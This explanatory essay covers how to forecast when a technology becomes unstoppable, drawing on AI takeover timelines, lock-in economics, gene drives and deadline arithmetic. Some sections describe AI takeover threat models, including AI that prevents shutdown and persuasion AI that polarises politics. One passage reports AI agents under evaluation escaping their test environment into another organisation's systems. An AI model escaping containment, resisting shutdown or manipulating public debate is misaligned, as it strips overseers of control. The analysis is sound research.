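# Forecasting when a speculative technology can no longer be stopped, and how to weigh the warning

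## What does it mean for a technology to become a fait accompli?

A fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact", is an outcome that those who opposed or doubted it can no longer prevent or reverse without giving up more than they are willing to. Some people warn that a technology that does not yet exist will do harm and become unstoppable after some date, and conclude that a government has to act before it can know whether they are right. Some physicists reasoned this way about nuclear weapons, and a number of AI researchers now reason this way about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a warning depends on a date, which could be any of several.

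A technology's arrival date is the date on which it first works as described. For the atomic bomb, that was July 1945, when American scientists first detonated one. By then it was well past the time when anyone could have kept every government from ever owning such a weapon. The point of no return, the date after which action can no longer change the outcome much, is harder to place. One historian might choose 1942, when the United States committed itself to the industrial effort. Another might choose the spring of 1939, when physicists in Paris published evidence that a splitting uranium nucleus releases the neutrons needed to split others, so that any capable government could see what to try. Holding back that publication would have taken time, because physicists in several rival countries would first have had to agree to keep quiet. The time between deciding to act and the action taking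 effect is the lead time. The latest start date is the point of no return minus the lead time. If the point of no return was the spring of 1939, the latest start date fell within weeks of the discovery of fission in December 1938, or possibly before it.

Expert opinion would have been little help. Enrico Fermi told colleagues in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and within four years he was overseeing the world's first reactor, according to the notes to the podcast interview *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The bomb is a fait accompli even though governments could still dismantle every warhead, because the people who would like them to do so have no way to make that happen without sacrificing more than they could bear.

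### Losing influence before the event

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, applied the same separation of dates to AI. Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, wrote the piece for the web forum LessWrong and began with career advice. If powerful AI is close, a plan that takes fifteen years to produce results may produce them too late. Kokotajlo thought the deadline was the point when the people working on the problem "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which could come years before an AI, or a group of them, holds political control of the world.

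Kokotajlo gave three examples. In one, a laboratory has built a superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can do) and keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue what its makers intend). Rivals will soon build and release their own, because there is no time to convince them of the danger. The AI conquest might take years, but nobody can now prevent it. Another example involves no superhuman system. Many weak, narrow AIs spread through the economy, capabilities improve faster than safety techniques, and AI is so profitable that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down. People then wish they had done the safety research sooner, or built a movement while the opposition was weaker. In the remaining example, AI is good at little except persuasion, and it has made public debate so partisan that no government or AI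 project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo allowed that the would-be reformers might also have lost the ability to think clearly.

In these stories, competitors, profits or factions remove the option of stopping while the machines are still formally under human command and no AI has seized anything. The stories describe a possible order of events, but they don't show how likely it is.

Kokotajlo quoted the philosopher Toby Ord in support. Ord had been telling Wiblin and colleagues what his estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century includes. It covers extinction and the irrevocable collapse of civilisation, but also cases such as climate change where the damage arrives long after anyone could have averted it. Ord's advice was to "focus on the time of action" rather than the time of the event. On his definition, an asteroid catastrophe, for example, happens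 before the impact, on the last day when someone could have launched a deflection mission or started stockpiling food in time to have enough.

AI forecasters have often looked to economic growth for a sign that the date is approaching. Two months after the first post, Kokotajlo argued against relying on it in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. Faster growth and a loss of influence would both follow from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances and after different delays, so anyone who expects them to coincide needs to explain why. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be worth the money if it directed a political faction from behind the scenes, but be far too expensive to replace office workers. Kokotajlo used European empire as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated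 the oceans, while world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up only around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on the analogy, and it is also limited because the conquered peoples could notice what was happening to them without output statistics. The case shows that an economic indicator can miss a loss of influence, but it doesn't show that the loss would be invisible.

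### Hard and soft points of no return

The confined AGI and the profitable narrow AIs rule out other futures in different ways. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI safety start-up Conjecture, named this difference in a 2025 LessWrong essay, *AI Timelines and Points of no return*. At the hard point of no return, AI systems are capable enough to stop people from switching them off. At the soft one, people could still switch them off but will not want to, because the economy, the armed forces, diplomacy or their love lives have come to depend on them. Alfour considers the soft point underrated, about as irrecoverable as the hard one, and quite likely to come first.

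*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws nearly the same line. It counts both "passively ceding control" and AI systems actively undermining control as loss of control, and it rated the AI of that time as not yet capable enough to cause such a loss. The evidence has changed since then. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and reached another organisation's live systems, and that a panel with a United Nations mandate called this an early warning of one route to losing control.

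The hard point is appealing because it is a specific event. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that switching on a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment is irreversible, and that nobody will ever regain control of it or change its goals. If that is right, the point of no return is the moment the system is switched on. It is right only if the system would resist human control and succeed, and sceptics dispute those claims.

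The soft point has no such definite marker. Rosenbacke argues that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time". On his definition, control exists only where a particular person can notice a serious failure, object to it, halt the system and reverse course, and would face consequences for doing nothing. An observer can at least ask whether a company or ministry still employs such a person, and look at how others treat anyone who objects. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism: a citizen's thoughts*, quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner's prediction that, once a technology is established, society dismisses those who reject its demands "as dreamers and fools".

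The replies to Alfour's essay include a small example. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because people liked it and asked for its return. One company satisfying its subscribers is very different from a world that cannot turn its machines off, but the case shows that public demand can reverse a withdrawal without any action by the model.

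Another reader objected that political will can recover, so losing it is not necessarily a point of no return. If nobody is willing to switch the systems off this year, somebody may be next year, after mass unemployment or an accident. Alfour replied that the term should cover only the case in which everything has become so captive that no independent will to govern remains. This definition answers the objection but makes the term harder to apply. Alfour also holds that it was once conceivable for a single G20 country to make banning superintelligence its own priority, and that it no longer is. The reader described several ways it might still happen, including an order from Xi Jinping and an election won on anger about jobs. Observers can see that political will is low, but to claim that the soft point has passed, they must also predict that it won't recover.

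### Whether influence has a last day

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, a critic accepted the practical advice but rejected the date, arguing that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of available interventions. If a one-kilogram ball is dropped, the moment when it becomes too late to stop it depends on the strength of the net. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum a second, so the deadline comes after two seconds with a net that can absorb 19.6 units, and after four with one twice as strong. It would therefore be odd to treat the deadline as a known fact and use it to decide how strong a net to buy. Ord's asteroid example shows the same dependence on available interventions. Ord was surprised to learn that existing deflection methods work only on smaller asteroids, the reason being that an asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass. No existing method could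 deflect one large enough to end humanity, so there is currently a deadline for storing food but none for deflection.

The critic also objected that influence is lost gradually, so its loss can't be dated the way a physical event like an AI takeover could be. On this view, some influence was lost when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A sharp last day of influence would be surprising and would need explaining.

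Kokotajlo largely agreed. The original post had conceded that control might slip away over several years and might have begun to do so already, and the later post says that the "day" will probably be an extended period. Kokotajlo answered that the date was always relative to a "we" with some present amount of influence, and that it marks when most of that remaining influence is gone. By that definition, the date cannot be in the past, however much influence people wasted earlier. The critic still objected that the post had treated the continuum as an afterthought when it was the underlying reality.

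The answer has a flaw that neither side mentioned. If "what is left" always means what is left today, the point of no return can keep moving later. Suppose influence halves every five years and the point of no return comes when a tenth of today's influence remains. That point is about seventeen years away now, and if we recalculate it in 2040, it will still be about seventeen years away. Fixing the starting year and stating how much influence is too little to bother with solves this problem.

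Once those two things are settled, a gradual loss of influence can be treated in the same way as a sudden one. Influence here means how much action can change the chance of the outcome. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in three if humanity continues to mostly ignore the risks, and at one in six given the efforts Ord expects people to make. The gap of about 17 percentage points is a rough measure of how much those efforts would reduce the risk. The figures below, which are invented, show how many percentage points action could cut from the chance of an unwanted outcome, depending on the year the action takes effect.

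| Action takes effect in | Influence fades slowly | Influence falls off a cliff |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 | 20 |
| 2030 | 16 | 19 |
| 2033 | 12 | 18 |
| 2036 | 8 | 2 |
| 2039 | 4 | 1 |

A government that will pay only for a reduction of at least ten points has until about the middle of 2034 in both columns. If it would accept five, it has almost four more years under the slow fade but less than one under the cliff. A date drawn from a smooth curve is still valid, but it depends heavily on how large a reduction the government thinks is worth paying for. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore honestly name different years, though they will name nearly the same one if the curve has a cliff.

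The date when a technology can no longer be stopped also depends on which outcome someone wants to prevent. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a proposal by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal treats the arrival of superintelligence as more or less a fait accompli, but holds that people can still slow it down until the world is ready. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had sounded more final in June 2025: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Will AI kill us all* (2026) takes the event horizon to mean a system that can improve itself without help, and asks whether AI has crossed it. Even if it has, that does not settle how much people can still do about the result.

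### The Collingridge dilemma

People tend to lose influence over a technology as they learn more about what it does. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this as a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In the early stages people could control a technology, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Fermi's 1939 remark clearly belongs to the early stage.

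Collingridge described change as becoming costly and slow, which is weaker than impossible. His description fits the soft point of no return and the definition of a fait accompli as something people cannot undo without giving up more than they would accept. At a hard point, they cannot undo it whatever they give up. The early ignorance does not have to be total either. Genus and Stirling, who complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's arguments, note that experience with similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes even when nobody yet knows how the new technology will operate. Collingridge's own remedy leaned towards technologies that people can correct later.

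People who warn of a future fait accompli are trying to resolve the dilemma early, while change is still easy, by using a forecast in place of the missing evidence. Their argument then depends heavily on the forecast, which they express in terms of probability.

### Four terms from probability

A probability distribution gives the values an unknown quantity might take and the chance of each. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives part of one for the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It puts the chance of a gap under three years at 25 per cent and under ten years at 50 per cent, which leaves 25 per cent for three to ten years and 50 per cent for anything longer.

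The median here is ten years, with half of the probability on either side. People often mistake a median for the date a forecaster expects. On these numbers, a ministry that planned to be ready in the tenth year would have an even chance of being late, and one chance in four of being at least seven years late.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, the chance that the event has still not happened is 90 per cent after one year, 81 per cent after two and 48 per cent after seven, so the median falls in the seventh year. Even a small rate makes an event likely over a long enough period. Ord uses this to set an upper limit on natural risks. If humanity had faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each of the 2,000 centuries it has existed, its chance of surviving until now would be 0.99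 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore have been much lower.

Expected value is the average of all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A 10 per cent chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 5 per cent reduces the expected loss by $5 billion, so by this measure it is worth buying at any lower price. If the government waits until the same safeguard can only cut the chance to 9 per cent, the safeguard is worth $1 billion.

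## What makes a technology hard to stop or undo?

A safeguard loses value when it is delayed, and how quickly depends on what is closing off the alternatives. Published instructions can spread in a day, a genetically altered mosquito spreads over generations, and a workforce may take decades to lose the skills it would need to return to older methods. The remedies also differ, as do the people who would have to pay for them.

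### Knowledge and copies

A single publication or demonstration can make a method impossible to withdraw. Once the fission results of 1939 were in print, no government could take that knowledge away from its rivals. A computer file is similarly hard to withdraw once strangers have downloaded it, since its owner would have to find and erase every copy. Copying takes minutes and almost any official response takes longer, so the latest start date for a response normally falls before the release.

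Even after the science behind a technology is published, a government can still control whatever else the technology requires. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large plant that inspectors can visit and air forces can destroy. This is a large part of why only nine countries have the bomb more than eighty years after the physics became public. Practical skill also fades, unlike published knowledge. In the 2000s the United States struggled to remake a classified warhead material, code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records and most of the people who knew the process had left.

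Cheap inputs remove much of this protection. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson (2016), a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the example of home kits for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, which were then coming on sale for about $200. In his view, once thousands of hobbyists can design microbes, society can either intervene earlier, in research and distribution, or "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine". Another option is to screen orders for made-to-order DNA, which hobbyists have to buy and which some suppliers already screen. But a government that relies on these suppliers has to keep them few and cooperative, and it can't do that indefinitely if the equipment keeps getting cheaper.

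### Organisms that spread themselves

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, whereas an ordinary gene passes to about half. The usual design carries instructions for a molecular cutter, which breaks the matching chromosome from the other parent in the cells that become eggs and sperm. The cell then repairs the break by copying the drive into the gap.

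Suppose a gene drive always copies itself successfully, does the animal no harm and spreads through a population that mixes freely. The share of chromosomes without the drive then squares in every generation. If a release puts the drive on 1 per cent of chromosomes, the share without it goes from 99 per cent to 98 and then 96, a change hardly anyone would notice. After six generations the drive is on 47 per cent of chromosomes, and after nine it is on 99 per cent. Tropical mosquitoes can produce nine generations in about a year. The spread would be slower in practice because populations are patchy and drives are imperfect, but it would not need further releases to continue.

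A gene drive could stop spreading if a mutation prevents its cutting enzyme from recognising the target DNA. Scientists could also release a second drive to overwrite the first, but it would also spread on its own and might leave part of the first one's genetic change in place. They could restock an area with unmodified insects if a laboratory had kept a colony. Some designs fade out after a limited number of generations, which makes them reversible but gives up some of the benefit.

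SciDev.Net's explainer *Malaria control* reported in November 2026 that gene-drive research was nearing Africa, raising questions about who controls its risks, rules and use. According to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, gene drives could transform the response to malaria, but countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. Some of that evidence can come only from a release, because cage experiments can show how a drive is inherited but not how it behaves in a wild population. For a drive that doesn't fade, that release may amount to deployment. Neighbouring countries also have a stake, because mosquitoes cross borders.

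Waiting also does permanent harm. Rosen argues in *Mosquitoes are a choice* that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people only need the courage to use it. Malaria, one such disease, kills around 600,000 people a year.

### Arthur's adoption model

People can also lose the choice between technologies through ordinary purchases that each buyer makes for good reasons. The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets well ahead, the remaining drivers adopt it too, and which side that is may depend on a dog running into the road. A technology has increasing returns to adoption if, as with a side of the road, each new user makes it more valuable to the next. This may happen because makers learn from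 experience or because users can share parts, files or training.

In Arthur's model, people replace worn-out machines one at a time with either variant A or variant B, and then keep what they bought. Suppose one group values A at 10 and B at 8, the other values A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a variant adds 0.1 to its value. The table gives the value of A minus that of B for a buyer from each group.

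| A's lead in adopters | Group that naturally prefers A | Group that naturally prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −2 |
| 10 | +3 | −1 |
| 20 | +4 | 0 |
| 21 | +4.1 | +0.1 |
| 100 | +12 | +8 |

While A's lead is below 20, each group buys the technology it naturally prefers. At 20, the second group is indifferent. Above 20, both groups buy A, so every sale widens the gap and B never sells again. This is lock-in, the state in which past adoption makes it too hard to change course. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, calls the threshold "a point of no return". There is a second such point, where B leads by more than 20.

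Buyers from the two groups arrive in random order, so until lock-in, A's lead goes up or down by one with each sale, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. From a level start, each variant has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Giving away ten units of A at the beginning raises its chance to 74 per cent. Lock-in from a level start takes 441 sales on average (21 squared, if an indifferent buyer sticks with the variant their group naturally prefers), so the time it takes depends on how fast sales happen. A phone app might get 441 users in a minute, while a type of power station might take half a century to reach the same number.

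After lock-in, a subsidy for the trailing technology works only if it is large enough to offset the leader's advantage. When A leads by 100, a subsidy of 5 on each unit of B achieves nothing, because even B's natural supporters are still 3 better off with A. A subsidy of just over 12 wins over everybody, and each sale of B then reduces the subsidy needed for the next by 0.1. A government that paid every buyer just enough to win over A's natural supporters would spend about 644 to bring the lead down to 20, where the contest reopens. If it had started when the lead was 30, it would have spent about 46, so waiting until the lead had roughly tripled made the intervention fourteen times as expensive. If the government keeps paying after the contest reopens, it drives A out instead, which is why Arthur called trying to keep two such technologies in balance a razor's edge.

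The better variant does not necessarily win. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each of its adopters, and B is worth 8 plus 0.2 for each of its adopters. Every buyer chooses A. After 100 sales, A is worth 20. B would be worth 28 if those people had bought it instead, but it is still worth 8 because nobody did. Arthur's possible historical examples include the petrol car, which overtook steam in North America after one or two temporarily better models appeared between 1896 and 1898, and the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes laid out in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming.

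The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. Someone who announces that technology A is bound to win may therefore help it win.

The model assumes that buyers must choose either A or B, so it explains why a successful technology is hard to replace with a rival, but not why people can't refuse the technology altogether. To explain that, B would have to stand for the old way of doing things, and the old way would have to get relatively worse with each person who left it. This is plausible for telephones and much less so for televisions. Returns can also level off once makers have little more to learn, and Arthur accepted that both variants might then survive. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it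 tends to share the market with other sources. A government can end even a perfect lock-in by decree, as Sweden did when it moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right early one morning in 1967.

### How common is a bad lock-in?

Two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the literature conflates three kinds of path dependence. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when a child starts parting their hair on the left and does so for life. In second-degree, the choice turns out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. In third-degree, people knew, or could have found out, that another option was worth more than it cost, and still didn't take it. Liebowitz and Margolis held that only the third is a market failure. They considered the first two common and the third very hard to establish.

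Liebowitz and Margolis argued that keeping an inferior technology is no mistake if switching would cost more than it gains. A factory owner sensibly keeps an old machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. When switching is worthwhile, somebody can profit from arranging it. The economic historian Paul David had repeated a claim that typists who changed from QWERTY to the rival Dvorak keyboard would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting. An employer who believed that could have retrained the whole office and kept the gains. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence that QWERTY is inferior, and also the common belief that VHS beat a better video format, Betamax. In a later encyclopedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior technologies had no empirical support in private markets, though "In nonmarket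 contexts less is known".

This criticism is strong against the idea that whole populations are stuck with products they would gladly pay to replace. It is weaker against a warning about a fait accompli, because the people who object to a technology are often not the ones using it. A technology can be hard to dislodge because it suits its users, even though it harms others who have no say in the purchase. Weapons and state surveillance also belong to the nonmarket contexts in which Margolis and Liebowitz thought the evidence was thin.

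Under their categories, a bad outcome is regrettable but not an error when nobody can foresee the harm, as in the early half of the Collingridge dilemma. A warning has to supply that foresight, and if it is sound, the same outcome becomes an avoidable mistake. If the warning is unsound, it only adds the burden of avoiding something that would have been fine.

### Dependence

Once a technology is adopted, some people would lose if it were withdrawn. Parson notes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and concrete and to go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and diffuse. By the time the harms are clear, firms have invested in the technology and workers have built careers around it, and they will lobby to keep it. These interests usually take years or decades to form, roughly the time it takes to build factories and train people.

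However, the case for control sometimes grows at least as fast as political resistance. Parson found that campaigners for pollution rules often failed in their first one or two attempts and then made progress. As the number of cars rose, it became harder to argue that exhaust fumes were too minor to regulate, while engineers were showing that cleaner engines were affordable. Regulation eventually came, though late. Parson adds the condition that the environment must be able to withstand the pollution in the meantime.

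People can also become dependent on a technology by losing skills they would need without it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects several examples. In one study, experienced endoscopists who had worked with an AI system for twelve weeks had a 21 per cent lower detection rate for precancerous growths when they worked without it. In another, 38 per cent of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of the autopilot, although their manual skills held up well.

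Park and colleagues built a model in which people learn by practising, forget what they delegate, and delegate more as the machine outperforms them. If people stop delegating, their skill *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1, grows at the rate α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*), where α is the speed of learning. Learning builds on existing skill, so it is very slow near zero. Park and colleagues put the recovery time at around 100/α, far longer than most institutions plan ahead, but their equation implies a much shorter one. Skill climbs from zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/α, only about twice the time it takes to go from half to nine-tenths. The bigger obstacle to recovery in the model is that people who have lost their skill keep delegating unless someone makes them stop. The problem is therefore largely one of incentives, which a rule can change. In the simulations, requiring people to do a fifth of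 tasks unaided preserved most of their ability.

### The first move

One actor can also settle a matter for everyone else in a single step. The political scientist Dan Altman has studied how states do this with land. In a fait accompli, a state takes something without asking, but little enough that the victim would rather accept the loss than fight. Altman compares this to a thief who grabs a wallet and bets that the owner won't give chase, whereas a robber who uses coercion threatens to shoot unless the owner hands it over, and one who uses brute force shoots first.

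According to *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, The National Interest's summary of Altman's 2017 study, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016, while only thirteen public threats led another state to give up land. After 1945, the figures were 82 seizures and two successful threats. The 112 cases include 28 immediate attempts by victims to retake land, which means victims responded this way to a third of the 84 original seizures. The count excludes outright conquests such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

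The aggressor has to guess how much the victim will tolerate. Russia guessed correctly in Crimea in 2014, at least in the short run, but Argentina guessed wrongly in the Falkland Islands in 1982. Altman's 2026 book covers 175 attempted conquests up to 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). The book traces many wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that went wrong, and it traces many of the land grabs to concerns about image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers.

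The same calculation can apply to technology. A company or government can release something expecting that others will find it easier to adapt than to force a withdrawal, and it can move in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger who tries to make gains this way and an opponent who sets red lines to prevent it. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman advised concentrating on deterrence and reversal rather than defence, and warned that a clear declaration is "no panacea". Tripwires are often better. For example, the Western troops in Cold War Berlin were too few to hold the city, but an attack on them would have drawn their governments into a war. A technological equivalent would be a penalty that takes effect automatically when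 somebody carries out a forbidden test, without a new vote on whether to enforce it.

Seized land can be recovered, as Britain recovered the Falklands, but a published design can't be withdrawn. Land also has only one holder at a time, so rivals must fight for it, while rivals who want a technology can copy it, and each copy makes withdrawal harder. The victim of a land grab is a state with an army, whereas the people a technology harms may be scattered over many countries and slow to realise that they have anything in common. A developer can also present the world with a fait accompli without meaning to. Altman's numbers are therefore no basis for estimating how often a technological first move would succeed, though they do show that actors with a lot to lose frequently accept a small loss.

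### What made late control easier or harder

Parson compared technological risks that the United States and other industrial democracies had managed well with ones they had managed badly. In each case he looked at whether regulators knew enough to choose a response and had the power to carry it out.

Regulators did best when a new product caused harm through a familiar substance. Parson points out that even disruptive innovations involve the same chemical elements, so officials who understand a pollutant can measure and limit it without understanding the machine that emits it.

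They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where nobody could calculate the risk of a rare disaster precisely. Fairly few organisations run these systems, and they are skilled. Engineers can add several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. Collingridge had regarded nuclear power as the clearest case of the dilemma, but Parson counts it a success. He compares the roughly 4,000 later cancer deaths projected from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone. He concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge a rare catastrophe, and that waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remain unsolved problems.

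Scientific research was also comparatively easy to control, because it depends on public funding and on small communities whose members know one another. In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules. Nothing terrible happened in that case or in the dispute over whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, though Parson acknowledges that this may have been luck.

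Control was harder when scientists discovered a new kind of harm from a product already in wide use. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until the 1970s, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that they destroy ozone. In such cases honest scientific doubt gets mixed up with manufacturers' self-interest, and control takes longer, though it did come in most of Parson's examples. Harm that depends on how people behave was even harder to control, because a regulator of smartphones or firearms, for example, has to influence millions of users and quickly runs into questions of liberty. Parson also notes that labels such as "nanotechnology", "cloning" and "artificial intelligence" each cover many different activities, so a rule that targets the label can easily miss the danger. Researchers readily got around clumsy laws against cloning,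 for example.

Parson offers these groups as illustrations, not as a complete classification, and someone else might sort the cases differently. The pattern is still useful for estimating a point of no return. Late control was easiest where a regulator could act on a few sites, a few funders or a measurable substance. Regulators lose that advantage as a technology moves from a few large facilities into ordinary homes, whatever its sales figures are.

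### A scale of reversibility

The examples run from changes that one manager can reverse in an afternoon to some that nobody can reverse at all.

| Difficulty | Example | What reversal takes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | An online product | A decision by its owner | The company and its customers |
| Moderate | Dirty exhaust from cars | Cleaner models as old cars wear out | Manufacturers and drivers |
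| Costly unless everyone moves together | The side of the road, a keyboard layout | An order or agreement that binds all users | Every user |
| Slow | Skills lost through delegation | Long practice without the machine | Workers and the people they serve |
| Dangerous | Nuclear arsenals, seized land | Disarmament by rivals, or war | States that give up protection, soldiers and civilians |
| Unproven | A gene drive established in the wild | A second drive or large-scale restocking | Governments and people across its range |
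| Physically impossible | A species lost without living specimens or usable DNA | Nothing now known | Nobody can pay |

Only the bottom row is irreversible no matter what people are willing to give up. Changes in the other rows could be reversed if people gave up enough, although for some of them nobody knows how much that would be. When people call one of those changes irreversible, they usually mean that reversing it would demand too much of those who would have to make the sacrifice.

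Often those people are not the ones who would benefit. In the example from Arthur's model, reopening the contest once A leads by 100 costs about 644. Suppose A also harms 2,000 bystanders by 1 each, and reopening the contest would spare them. The reversal is then worth about three times its cost, but A's users have no reason to pay for it, and the bystanders would each have to contribute about a third of what they stand to gain. If nobody can collect the money, A stays. Liebowitz and Margolis would count the difficulty of collecting it as another switching cost, which depends on who is collecting. A government that can tax the bystanders may be able to fund the reversal easily, while a campaign group that has to persuade them one by one may be unable to fund it at all.

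How much people would lose by giving up a technology, and how much loss they will accept, can both change after the technology is established. A good substitute reduces the losses, as it did for chlorofluorocarbons, and an accident can make voters accept losses that they refused the year before. Wider adoption makes the technology harder to give up. Someone who forecasts that a technology will be irreversible by a certain year is also forecasting what substitutes will exist by then and who will be able to bear the losses.

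## How does a forecast become a deadline for action?

Suppose a ministry accepts a forecast that a technology will pass its point of no return in ten years. It expects to need six years to draft a law, get it through parliament and train inspectors. Subtracting six from ten gives a latest start date four years away, so the ministry can apparently wait until then. This calculation works if both numbers are certain, but the ten years is usually only the median of a wide range.

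### The chance of being too late

A better calculation uses the whole range. If the point of no return is *T* years away, the government starts in *t* years, and the lead time is *L* years, then the action takes effect in *t* + *L* years. It comes too late if *T* is smaller than that, so the chance of being too late is P(*T* < *t* + *L*).

The easiest case is a constant hazard rate. A median of ten years requires a rate of about 6.9 per cent a year (the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693, divided by 10). The chance that the point of no return is still ahead then halves every ten years, so

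P(*T* < *t* + *L*) = 1 − 0.5^((*t* + *L*)/10)

If the ministry starts today, at the beginning of the supposed four years of slack, *t* + *L* is 6 and the chance of being too late is already 34 per cent. If it starts in two years, the chance is 43 per cent.

Someone therefore has to decide how much risk of failure is acceptable before anyone can set a deadline. If ministers will accept 10 per cent, the law has to be in force within about a year and a half, when the chance that the point of no return has passed reaches 10 per cent. With a lead time of six years, they should have started four and a half years ago. If they will accept 25 per cent, they should have started almost two years ago. If they will accept 50 per cent, they have four years left to start. Missing the latest start date is no reason to give up, because a ministry that starts today still has about a two in three chance of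 getting the law in force in time.

Because the hazard is constant, if the ministry waits two years and the point of no return has not come, a fresh calculation gives 34 per cent again. That figure leaves out the 13 per cent risk the ministry ran of losing its chance during those two years. (The 13 per cent, plus 34 per cent of the remaining 87, makes up the original 43.) The ministry can also make the fresh calculation only if it knows that the point of no return is still ahead, which is hard to know when influence is lost gradually.

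Lead time enters the formula in the same way as delay, so cutting it by a year reduces the risk of being too late as much as starting a year sooner. With a lead time of three years, the chance that starting today would be too late is 19 per cent. A ministry that is not ready to act can still draft the law and train the inspectors. If that takes three years and halves the lead time, the ministry would then face the same 34 per cent risk as if it had committed itself at the outset.

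### Forecasts with the same median

The next table shows the percentage chance of being too late for forecasts of different shapes, all with a median of ten years and a lead time of six. In the bell curve, about two-thirds of the probability lies within three years of the median. In the front-loaded forecast (a lognormal distribution), a quarter of the probability falls in the first three years and the rest trails off over many decades.

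| Government starts | Constant hazard | Bell curve | Front-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 34 | 9 | 39 |
| In 2 years | 43 | 25 | 45 |
| In 4 years | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| In 6 years | 56 | 75 | 54 |

Subtracting the lead time from the median gives four years in every column, but the risk that starting today is already too late ranges from 9 to 39 per cent.

The faster the risk is rising, the more urgent it is to start, but a risk that is already high can be rising slowly. In the front-loaded forecast, a two-year delay adds about 6 percentage points to a risk of 39 per cent. In the bell-curve forecast, the same delay adds 16 points to a risk of 9 per cent, and the next two years add another 25. A government facing the bell-curve forecast is therefore the least likely to have missed its chance already, but has the most to lose by waiting.

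Governments are often unsure of the lead time too. Suppose it is equally likely to be two years or ten, which still averages six. Under the constant hazard, this uncertainty slightly lowers the risk of starting today, to 31 per cent. Under the bell curve, it raises the risk from 9 to 25 per cent, because a ten-year lead time falls on the steep part of the curve. A confident forecast of the technology is therefore of limited use to a government that does not know how long its own procedures take.

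A forecaster's median may also apply only to the cases in which the technology arrives. If there is a 40 per cent chance that it never does, the 34 per cent in the first column falls to 20. It is harder to establish how accurate any of these distributions can be than to do the arithmetic.

### Mosca's inequality

Computer security has used this kind of calculation for years. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a software company sign an update so users can tell it is genuine. A large enough quantum computer could break the common versions using Shor's algorithm. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations have to replace this cryptography before such a machine exists, and even sooner if their data must stay secret for a long time.

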